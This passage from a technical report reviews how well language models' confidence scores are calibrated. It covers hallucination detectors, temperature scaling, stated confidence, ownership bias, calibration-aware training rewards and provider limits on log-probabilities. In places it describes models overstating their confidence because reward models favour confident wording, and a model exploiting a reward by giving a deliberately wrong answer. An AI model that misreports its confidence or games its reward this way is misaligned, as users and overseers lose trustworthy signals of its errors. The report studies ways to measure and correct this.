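| Wrong answers | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Right answers | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All answers | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 flagged answers, or about 16%, are wrong. A reviewer would find 35 errors by reading the flagged answers and about 11 by reading 225 answers at random, so the detector saves a lot of work. But a chatbot that withheld every flagged answer would suppress more than five right answers for each wrong one and still deliver 15 wrong answers.

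The detector in this example is better than most in the free-text tests. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 70% of errors at a 20% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.83. Average log-probability achieved about 0.67 on GPT-4o-mini. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that AUROC would catch only 41% of the errors, and about 10% of its flags would be correct.

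Benchmarks hide this problem because their questions are hard. The median error rate in the tests by Villani and colleagues was 27%. At that rate, 56% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. AUROC would be the same in both settings because it does not depend on the error rate.

Rare errors also make it harder to choose a threshold. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 graded questions to choose one, but their models got between 13% and 71% of the answers wrong. If only 5% are wrong, a sample of 20 contains one error on average and none 36% of the time. The operator would need hundreds of graded answers to estimate how many errors a threshold catches. At that error rate, the detector in the table could flag no more than 3.7% of the right answers if half of its flags were to be correct and it were to catch 70% of the errors.

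## Attempts to restore a usable confidence signal

Researchers have tried to improve a tuned model's confidence scores by rescaling its output probabilities, asking it for a different kind of score, or training it further. These methods usually lower calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy, but there is less evidence that they make right answers score higher than wrong ones. Temperature scaling and a fine-tuning method from Xiao and colleagues adjust the output probabilities. Most other methods have the model state its confidence in words or numbers, and do not aim to correct the probabilities.

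### Temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions

Temperature scaling does not reduce accuracy, and Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models on three question sets with a single temperature of 2.5. In practice, an operator fits the temperature on one set of graded questions and then applies it to whatever users ask.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well such a temperature works on new questions. For each of four chat models, they fitted a temperature on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science). They then measured expected calibration error (ECE) for the top answer, first on new questions from the same three datasets and then on ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for fitting.

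| Model | Same sets, before | Same sets, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

On the familiar datasets, temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo and 25% for Mistral. ARC-Challenge was easier for all four models, so a temperature that suited the harder questions could leave them underconfident there. Without graded answers from the new task, an operator can't tell whether scaling will remove most of the error, as it did for Vicuna, or little of it, as it did for OLMo.

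Even a temperature that fits perfectly improves calibration only, since it hardly changes the order of the answers.

### Asking the model for its confidence

In 2023, the companies behind the most popular chat models generally did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked the models to state how likely their answers were to be right. In one version, the prompt asks for two guesses and a probability for each, and the guess with the higher probability counts as the answer. They compared this with drawing ten answers to each question and using the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. The table shows the results for 1,000 TriviaQA questions. "Area" means the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better.

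| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, stated | Area, ten samples | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.869 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.025 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.915 | 0.875 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.882 | 0.918 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.060 | 0.865 | 0.815 |

This experiment estimated the tuned model's probabilities from ten samples instead of reading log-probabilities from the model, though later papers often cite it as proof that stated confidence is better calibrated than those probabilities. If a model would give the same answer 93% of the time, all ten samples will agree about half the time, making the estimate 1.0. Tian and colleagues found that 20 samples were not meaningfully better for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so coarse estimates are probably not the main cause of the difference in calibration. But the experiment doesn't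 show how stated confidence compares with the actual token probabilities.

Ranking improves much less consistently than ECE. For Claude 1, the area fell on all three question sets, including a drop from 0.786 to 0.693 on the science questions in SciQ. Asking for two guesses can also change accuracy, which affects the area, so a change of a few hundredths may not reflect a difference in how the answers are ordered.

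Asking the model for more guesses improved calibration on some questions. On SciQ, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ECE was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident if they first consider other answers. On TruthfulQA, a question set about misconceptions, the two-guess version had an ECE of 0.361, but fitting a temperature lowered it to 0.115. The same correction lowered the ECE of the sampled probabilities only from 0.451 to 0.317.

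Temperature scaling barely improved the calibration of a sampled version of P(True), in which the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether its answer was true. The method's ECE on TruthfulQA stayed at 0.47, probably because many of the estimates were exactly 0 or 1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite ranking of these scores in 2026. They showed six tuned open-weight models each MMLU question with one of its four options at a time and asked how likely that option was to be right. With the chat template, average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.61 for a stated percentage and 0.50 for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The stated percentages and phrases were also poorly calibrated in the base models, with average ECEs of 0.39 and 0.34.

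Rating every option is a much harder test than the one from 2023. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and states 85% confidence in every option it is shown, its ECE is 0.05 on its own answers. Its ECE across all four options is 0.60, because only one in four is right. A test restricted to the model's own answers can miss such a constant score unless it also measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

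However, a hallucination detector only has to score answers the model has actually given, and three of the four ratings concern answers it would usually not give. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also selected each percentage from the model's probabilities instead of letting the model write it freely. They corrected the probability of every possible figure for how probable it was without the question, then took the highest, which may differ from the figure a user would see. Their experiment is good evidence that stated percentages can be badly inflated, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result for a model's own answers.

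### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also suspected that part of the inflation came from who appeared to have given the answer. They placed identical answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in each. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. They call this effect *ownership bias*.

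The operator can therefore repair the signal by starting a new conversation after the model has answered, pasting the answer into the user's message and asking how likely it is to be right. Accuracy stays the same because the answer doesn't change, and the method adds only one short query. The table shows the average results for the six models on all four options.

| Score | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant's answer | ECE, user's answer | Brier score, user's answer |
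|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

Making the answer appear to come from the user improved the calibration of P(True) much more in some models than in others. In Llama 3.1 70B, the change lowered ECE from 0.113 to 0.022, slightly better than the base model, but in Qwen3 4B it lowered ECE only from 0.214 to 0.212. The effect also appeared when models judged a single free-text answer instead of listed options. On the maths problems in GSM8K, ECE for P(True) fell by 0.142 on average. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the reduction was 0.077.

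Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, would push confidence in the opposite direction, so it cannot explain the result. The wording of the prompts may explain some of it. Besides placing the text in different positions, one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

A drop in confidence would lower ECE here even if it applied equally to right and wrong options, because the models were overconfident and three in four options were wrong. One pattern does suggest better discrimination. For many wrong options, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60% when the assistant did. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC, so the size of any gain in ranking is unknown.

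Assigning 0.25 to every option, regardless of the question, gives a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's message, the average for phrases was slightly better than that, and the averages for P(True) and percentages were worse. Taken as probabilities, the confidence scores were therefore hardly more useful on average than a constant, although they may still be useful for ranking the options.

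### Reward models that favour confident wording

Stated confidence can be inflated because reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and compared two copies of the same response. Each copy had an added line such as "Confidence: 9", with a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response.

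They proposed two changes to the PPO stage of RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four responses, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, each with a high confidence $h$ and a low one $l$. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

which teaches the reward model $R$ to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The second change, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but removes the stated confidence $s$ before scoring the response. It then adjusts the score $\hat r$ according to how it compares with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

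$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

If the running average is 1, a response that scores 2 and states a confidence of 0.9 gets 2.8, while one that scores 0 with the same confidence gets −0.8. If the second response had stated a confidence of 0.1, it would get 0.8.

Both methods use the reward model's score in place of correctness, which saves the cost of grading answers. But a fluent falsehood that scores well gets a higher reward if it also claims high confidence. The PPO-C reward is also linear in $s$, so it pushes confidence in the right direction but is always highest at 0 or 1, even when the accurate probability is a value such as 0.7.

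The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. Each score is for stated confidence and is an average of the paper's values for six question sets. The third row is a control in which the training prompts asked for confidence but the reward model was unchanged.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
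| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

The control row is the best evidence that biased reward models do harm. When the reward model could score the confidence statements, ECE rose and AUROC fell almost to chance. Both fixes lowered ECE below that of ordinary PPO with little or no loss of accuracy, and ratings of the models' general chat ability changed only slightly. But AUROC stayed around 0.55, so the models mainly stated lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. PPO-C had the best calibration but a slightly lower AUROC than ordinary PPO.

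The first two rows also bear on whether RLHF worsens calibration, because they isolate the PPO stage. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO did worsen it, but average ECE for Llama3-8B fell slightly, mostly because accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B, under the same conditions, average ECE rose from 0.396 to 0.401. These changes are far smaller than the gaps between many released base models and their tuned versions. However, they are changes in the calibration of stated confidence, and PPO may have changed the token probabilities more.

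A version of the same idea for DPO did improve the ranking. It adds the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss and trains an existing DPO model further. On Mistral-7B with reasoning, averaged over the six sets, AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.657 and ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.184, while accuracy rose by about one point. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs raised AUROC to 0.609 and lowered ECE to 0.241, so some of the improvement came from the extra data.

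### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse. To correct it, their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), starts from the finished chat model, since developers often don't release earlier versions. CFT trains the model for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the log loss of the correct letter. This loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong letter, so training lowers the probability of wrong answers more than it raises the probability of right ones.

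They also tested a stronger version, regularised CFT (RCFT), which trains on the text of the question as well as the answer. To keep calibration from deteriorating, it adds a second loss computed in two alternating steps:

1. Sort the training questions into ten bins by the model's confidence, and compute the share of right answers in each bin.
2. Train the model to move its confidence on each question towards that share.

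For instance, if the model is right on 70% of the questions to which it assigns a confidence of about 0.95, the second loss pulls those confidences towards 0.70. The table gives ECE and accuracy on the three datasets used for training, except where it names ARC-Challenge.

| Model | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | ECE on ARC-Challenge, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
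| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.069 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.042 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

CFT had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for every model on the familiar question sets, and accuracy rose by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, CFT did far better than temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, slightly worse for Vicuna, and about the same for the Llama model. Temperature scaling needs only the logits and a few minutes of computation, so it makes sense to try it first.

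RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, but by only two to eight points on ARC-Challenge, no more than CFT did. The model seems to have learned mostly things specific to the three training sets. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues used the calibration loss alone. ECE fell almost to zero, but the model answered at random and was right 25% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions with a threshold, defined as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. A model below the threshold can be calibrated without losing accuracy, but one above it must have some calibration error. In their account, tuned chat models start below the threshold and RCFT raises their accuracy above it. However, this trade-off isn't logically necessary for the top answer, because a model that is right on 85% of questions could assign 0.85 to its top option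 every time and have an ECE of zero. If there is a threshold, it must come from what a network can learn in practice, and they leave its value open.

CFT also appears to preserve the gains from preference training. With GPT-4 as the judge, responses from models trained with CFT won between 46% and 62% of comparisons with those of the original models. The main results don't include AUROC, so they show better calibration but don't establish that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. They also cover only multiple-choice questions answered with an option letter, where training on graded answers directly adjusts the token probability that the evaluator later measures.

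### Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward

The usual RLVR reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

They call the method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. To see why it favours honest confidence, suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

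$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is a penalty that disappears only when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.45 and stating 1.0 earns 0.40. The first term, $p^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The choice of the Brier score also matters. With log loss instead, the expected reward for an honest answer would be $p$ minus the entropy of a coin toss that lands heads with probability $p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. On those questions, the model would get a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence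 of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary correctness reward. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets, including trivia, science and maths.

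| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's stated confidence was better calibrated than the RLVR model's and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR's accuracy was 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for RLVR, and 56.2% on the other datasets, compared with 53.9%. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct, takes a lot of compute to run and did worse than RLCR.

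On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probability had the best AUROC, 0.72, so it ranked answers at least as well as the confidence that RLCR trained the model to state. It was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. Since accuracy was 63%, that ECE implies an average probability of about 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore flag almost no answers, but small differences just below 1 still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

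That advantage did not carry over to a second experiment, in which the researchers trained on maths problems. There, the answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. The researchers point out that a model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so it is almost certain which tokens come next by the time it writes the final answer. On the maths sets, AUROC was 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence and 0.78 for the separate classifier. RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the RLVR model's stated confidence, and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.7% and 72.9%.

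A short supervised phase before RLCR, using 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, raised AUROC on maths to 0.78. But it also reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. This was the largest loss in any of these comparisons. Damani and colleagues suspect that this phase made the model forget some of what it knew.

RLCR differs from ordinary RLVR in its reward and its prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate their effects, the researchers added the analysis to the RLVR model and removed it from the RLCR model. On HotpotQA, the analysis lowered the RLVR model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote fewer than half as many tokens. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from the reward.

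RLCR's excellent result on HotpotQA may be partly due to the missing paragraphs. A model can learn to state low confidence when the evidence is absent from the prompt, which is easier than judging whether it remembers an obscure fact correctly. On the other six sets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was the best in the comparison but still high. When the model gave different answers to the same question from these sets in repeated attempts, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1.

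### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's reduces accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and an ordinary correctness reward, its average confidence on AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration error in the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. RLCR reduced the overconfidence, but the model solved fewer problems than with GRPO alone.

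They attribute this to a conflict between two gradients, the direction of change to the model that raises accuracy and the direction that lowers calibration error. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that its right responses to a question tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose half of its responses are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. Training for accuracy makes the right responses more frequent. If their share rises to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.91, although an overconfident model needs lower confidence.

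This argument computes the calibration gradient as if accuracy were fixed. In the example, accuracy rises to 0.60, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. The gap shrinks in general because moving a share of the responses from wrong to right raises accuracy by that share, but raises average confidence by only the share times the difference in confidence between the right and wrong responses, which is less than 1. The proof therefore doesn't establish that better accuracy makes an overconfident model's calibration worse. RLCR's expected reward, $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, also shows that the best answer and a calibrated confidence can be optimal together.

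A combined reward could still slow learning because the training algorithm applies it to the whole response, so sound reasoning gets less credit when the confidence stated after it is low. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 0.36 with a stated confidence of 0.2 and 0.99 with a stated confidence of 0.9.

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the method Ma and colleagues propose, removes this interference by applying only the correctness reward to the reasoning and answer tokens and only a calibration reward to the tokens of the stated confidence. The confidence target combines the outcome of the individual response with the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for that question. If five of eight responses are right, that share is 0.625, a much less noisy target than a single 0 or 1. But the share is the same for all eight responses, so it teaches the model how hard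 the question is, and the model can learn which of its answers to trust only from the individual outcomes.

On five maths benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It reduced Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128. Some of that reduction came from the model's higher average accuracy, which rose by 11.8%.

The accuracy loss that Ma and colleagues report for RLCR is much larger than the 0.2 points that Damani and colleagues measured on maths. Damani and colleagues trained a base model and included grade-school arithmetic in their tests, whereas Ma and colleagues started from a post-trained model and included competition problems from AIME and AMC. An AIME paper has only 15 problems, so a few more or fewer correct solutions can shift the result on that benchmark by several points. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration may be real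 for hard problems, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show when it appears.

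## What can be measured on commercial models

An operator can use a model's output probabilities only if the provider returns them. By late 2026, OpenAI did not return them for its strongest model, and Google's support varied from month to month. Operators of these models mostly have to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers.

### Which models return log-probabilities

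According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, developers can request the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. Whether the request works depends on the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-5.2*.

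| Models | Log-probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Never, because reasoning cannot be turned off | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off, which is the default | September 2026 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Never | September 2026 |

The older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models answer without a separate reasoning stage and return log-probabilities, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027. Villani and colleagues tested their detector on GPT-4o-mini, which has the same shutdown date, and Goldshtein and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-4.1. Some of the best evidence about detection on commercial models therefore comes from models that operators soon won't be able to use.

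Google announced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* suggests using them to judge confidence in a classification and to evaluate answers based on retrieved documents. The reference page of LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, gives a limit of 20 candidate tokens per position. By August 2026, however, a developer, J_Kvt, had reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of these models returned log-probabilities through Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

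Anthropic's API for its Claude models did not offer log probabilities in 2025. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read every token probability, including those for the model's reasoning.

The limit of 20 candidates is high enough for HALT and GURI. But a score based on entropy over the whole vocabulary, such as the Calibrated Entropy Score, can only be approximated. If the top 20 candidates have a total probability of 0.98 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the remaining 0.02 could add as much as 0.31 to the entropy at that position. The error is usually much smaller, because at most positions the top candidates have nearly all the probability.

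### Signals that stopped working

Several developers have reported losing access to output probabilities they were using as a confidence signal. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users wrote that Gemini 2.5 Flash began rejecting their requests overnight, though they had not changed their code. One of them dated the change to 24 October, apparently in 2025. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported the same problem with preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and another user added that 2.5 had stopped working too. J_Kvt could later get probabilities from 2.5 Flash, so Google seems to have restored them for that model.

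Switching to a newer interface can also remove access to log probabilities. A developer moving an application to Google's Interactions API found that it lacked the older API's log-probability settings (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

OpenAI's documented rules don't cover every failure either. In January 2026, a developer wrote in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that they wanted to use token probabilities as a confidence score for classification labels. With reasoning off, this worked until they turned on Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the reply into a fixed format. The list of log-probabilities then came back empty. This is unfortunate because a single label from a fixed list is the kind of answer whose token probability is easiest to interpret. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, other users reported failed requests on GPT-5.2.

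These are individual reports of missing data, and they don't show whether a model upgrade made probabilities less reliable. Missing probabilities are easy to notice, but if a provider changes the model and its probabilities shift, the detector keeps running with a threshold that no longer fits.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap way to detect such a change. The method repeatedly requests a single token of output, averages each token's log-probability across the requests, and applies a statistical test to the averages. A single comparison isn't enough because the same request usually returns slightly different log-probabilities each time. An operator could run the test regularly and grade a new sample of answers whenever the test detects a change. The method works only on models that return log-probabilities, so it cannot monitor GPT-6 Astra.

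Because confidence varies between identical requests, the detector may flag an answer near the threshold on one run and pass it on the next.

### Why the final answer's probability means little after reasoning

Even if providers returned log-probabilities for reasoning models, the probability of the final answer would reveal little about whether it is right. A reasoning model first writes a trace, which is the text of its working, and then an answer based on it. The probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over all the traces $t$ the model could have written:

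$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, t).$$

The log-probabilities of an answer give only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, t)$, for the one trace the model wrote. By then, the model has usually worked out its answer and only has to copy it.

Suppose a model has to work out how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs if the posts stand 10 metres apart. The right answer is 7, because the fence needs a post at both ends. In 60% of its reasoning traces, the model counts both end posts and concludes that the answer is 7. In the other 40%, it leaves one out and concludes that the answer is 6. When it then writes its final answer, it gives the number it concluded a probability of 0.99 and the other number 0.01. A detector that uses the answer's probability therefore gets 0.99 whether the answer is right or wrong.

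The probability of 7 over all traces is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, so the entropy over the two answers is 0.67. Once a trace is fixed, the entropy falls to 0.06, so more than 90% of the model's uncertainty is about which trace it will write. Damani and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the answer's token probability ranked maths answers barely better than chance.

The probabilities inside the trace contain some of the missing information. At the point where the model either adds the last post or omits it, the next token might have a probability of 0.6. But the trace may contain thousands of tokens, and many of them have low probabilities only because the model could have phrased the step differently. A detector would have to find the few that determine the answer.

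OpenAI does not allow this approach while reasoning is on. With reasoning off, an operator can ask GPT-5.2 to outline its steps before answering, which OpenAI recommends to improve the answer. The steps are part of the ordinary output, so the log-probabilities cover them too. But the operator loses the model's built-in reasoning and has to check whether the answers are still accurate enough.

Another option is to run the finished answer through an open-weight model, as Shapiro and colleagues did in most of their tests of HALT. But the open-weight model's probabilities don't measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

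### Recovering the signal by sampling, and what it costs

An operator can estimate $P(a \mid x)$ without log-probabilities by asking the question several times and counting the answers. If six of ten attempts at the fence problem give the answer 7 and four give 6, the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An alarm that flags answers below 0.9 would flag both, although each individual response looks certain.

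The cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts because each one needs its own trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each question takes 500 input tokens and each attempt produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, one attempt costs $0.155, nearly all of it for output. The table shows what more attempts cost and how well they would reveal the uncertainty in the fence problem.

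| Attempts per question | Cost of 1,000 questions | Standard error of the estimate | Chance that all attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $155 | none available | 100% |
| 3 | $465 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 10 | $1,550 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 40 | $6,200 | 0.08 | below 0.1% |

With only three attempts, the model would look certain about the fence problem more than a quarter of the time. Ten attempts would almost always show that its answers disagree, but ten is too few to distinguish between high levels of confidence.

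The operator can save money by making three attempts first and seven more only if those three disagree. If the first three agree on 80% of questions, the average falls from ten attempts per question to 4.4. But when the true split is 60 to 40, as in the fence problem, the operator will stop early with the wrong answer 6.4% of the time.

Requesting several responses to a prompt together saves time but not much money. OpenAI's chat API accepts requests for up to 128 responses, and OpenAI charges for the tokens generated in every response. Not every model supports every setting.

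Agreement between attempts also depends on settings that the operator may not control. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on, along with top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. The provider therefore controls how much the attempts vary. If it lowered the temperature, the attempts would agree more often even though the model itself had not changed, and an operator's old threshold would let more errors through.

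Sampling also cannot recover uncertainty that training has removed from the model. If nearly every reasoning trace leaves out the post at the end of the fence, ten attempts will agree on the wrong answer, 6. The tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on competition maths were generally overconfident even when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. An operator therefore still has to grade some answers to find out how often answers with a given level of agreement are right.

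### Calibration results for closed models

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tested how well stated confidence and answer frequency matched accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They first asked each model to state its confidence in its answer as a percentage. More confident answers were right more often, but every model overstated its confidence. They then asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal.

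That result is encouraging for sampling, since it shows that a reasoning model's answers can vary about as much as they should. However, it is two years old and covers only short factual questions. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones, but the test included no base models, so it cannot show what post-training did.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of closed models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, their set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then computed the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Every model they tested had a calibration error above 70% and answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly.

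These errors look worse than almost any other calibration result, partly because the researchers rejected candidate questions that leading models could answer, which keeps accuracy low. If a model states 90% confidence on every question and is right on 8% of them, its calibration error is 82%. The errors still show that the models failed to recognise questions beyond their ability, but are a poor guide to calibration on ordinary questions.

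For the same reason, a newer model's lower calibration error on this test does not necessarily mean that its stated confidence has become more informative. If the model in the example improved to 45% accuracy but still stated 90% confidence every time, its calibration error would fall from 82% to 45%. Evaluators comparing model generations should report AUROC, or at least the average stated confidence, alongside the calibration error.

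Neither test measured token probabilities, which may be better or worse calibrated than stated confidence.

Companies themselves have published little on calibration since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine included results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration results. The researchers describe their review as illustrative and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The review does not cover GPT-6 Astra.

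None of these reports repeats the comparison of calibration before and after post-training that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Outside researchers cannot make this comparison themselves because companies rarely release the base versions of their closed models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers cannot read the tuned model's probabilities either. The companies have access to the base models and the probabilities, and most of the benchmarks in their reports already label each answer right or wrong, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.
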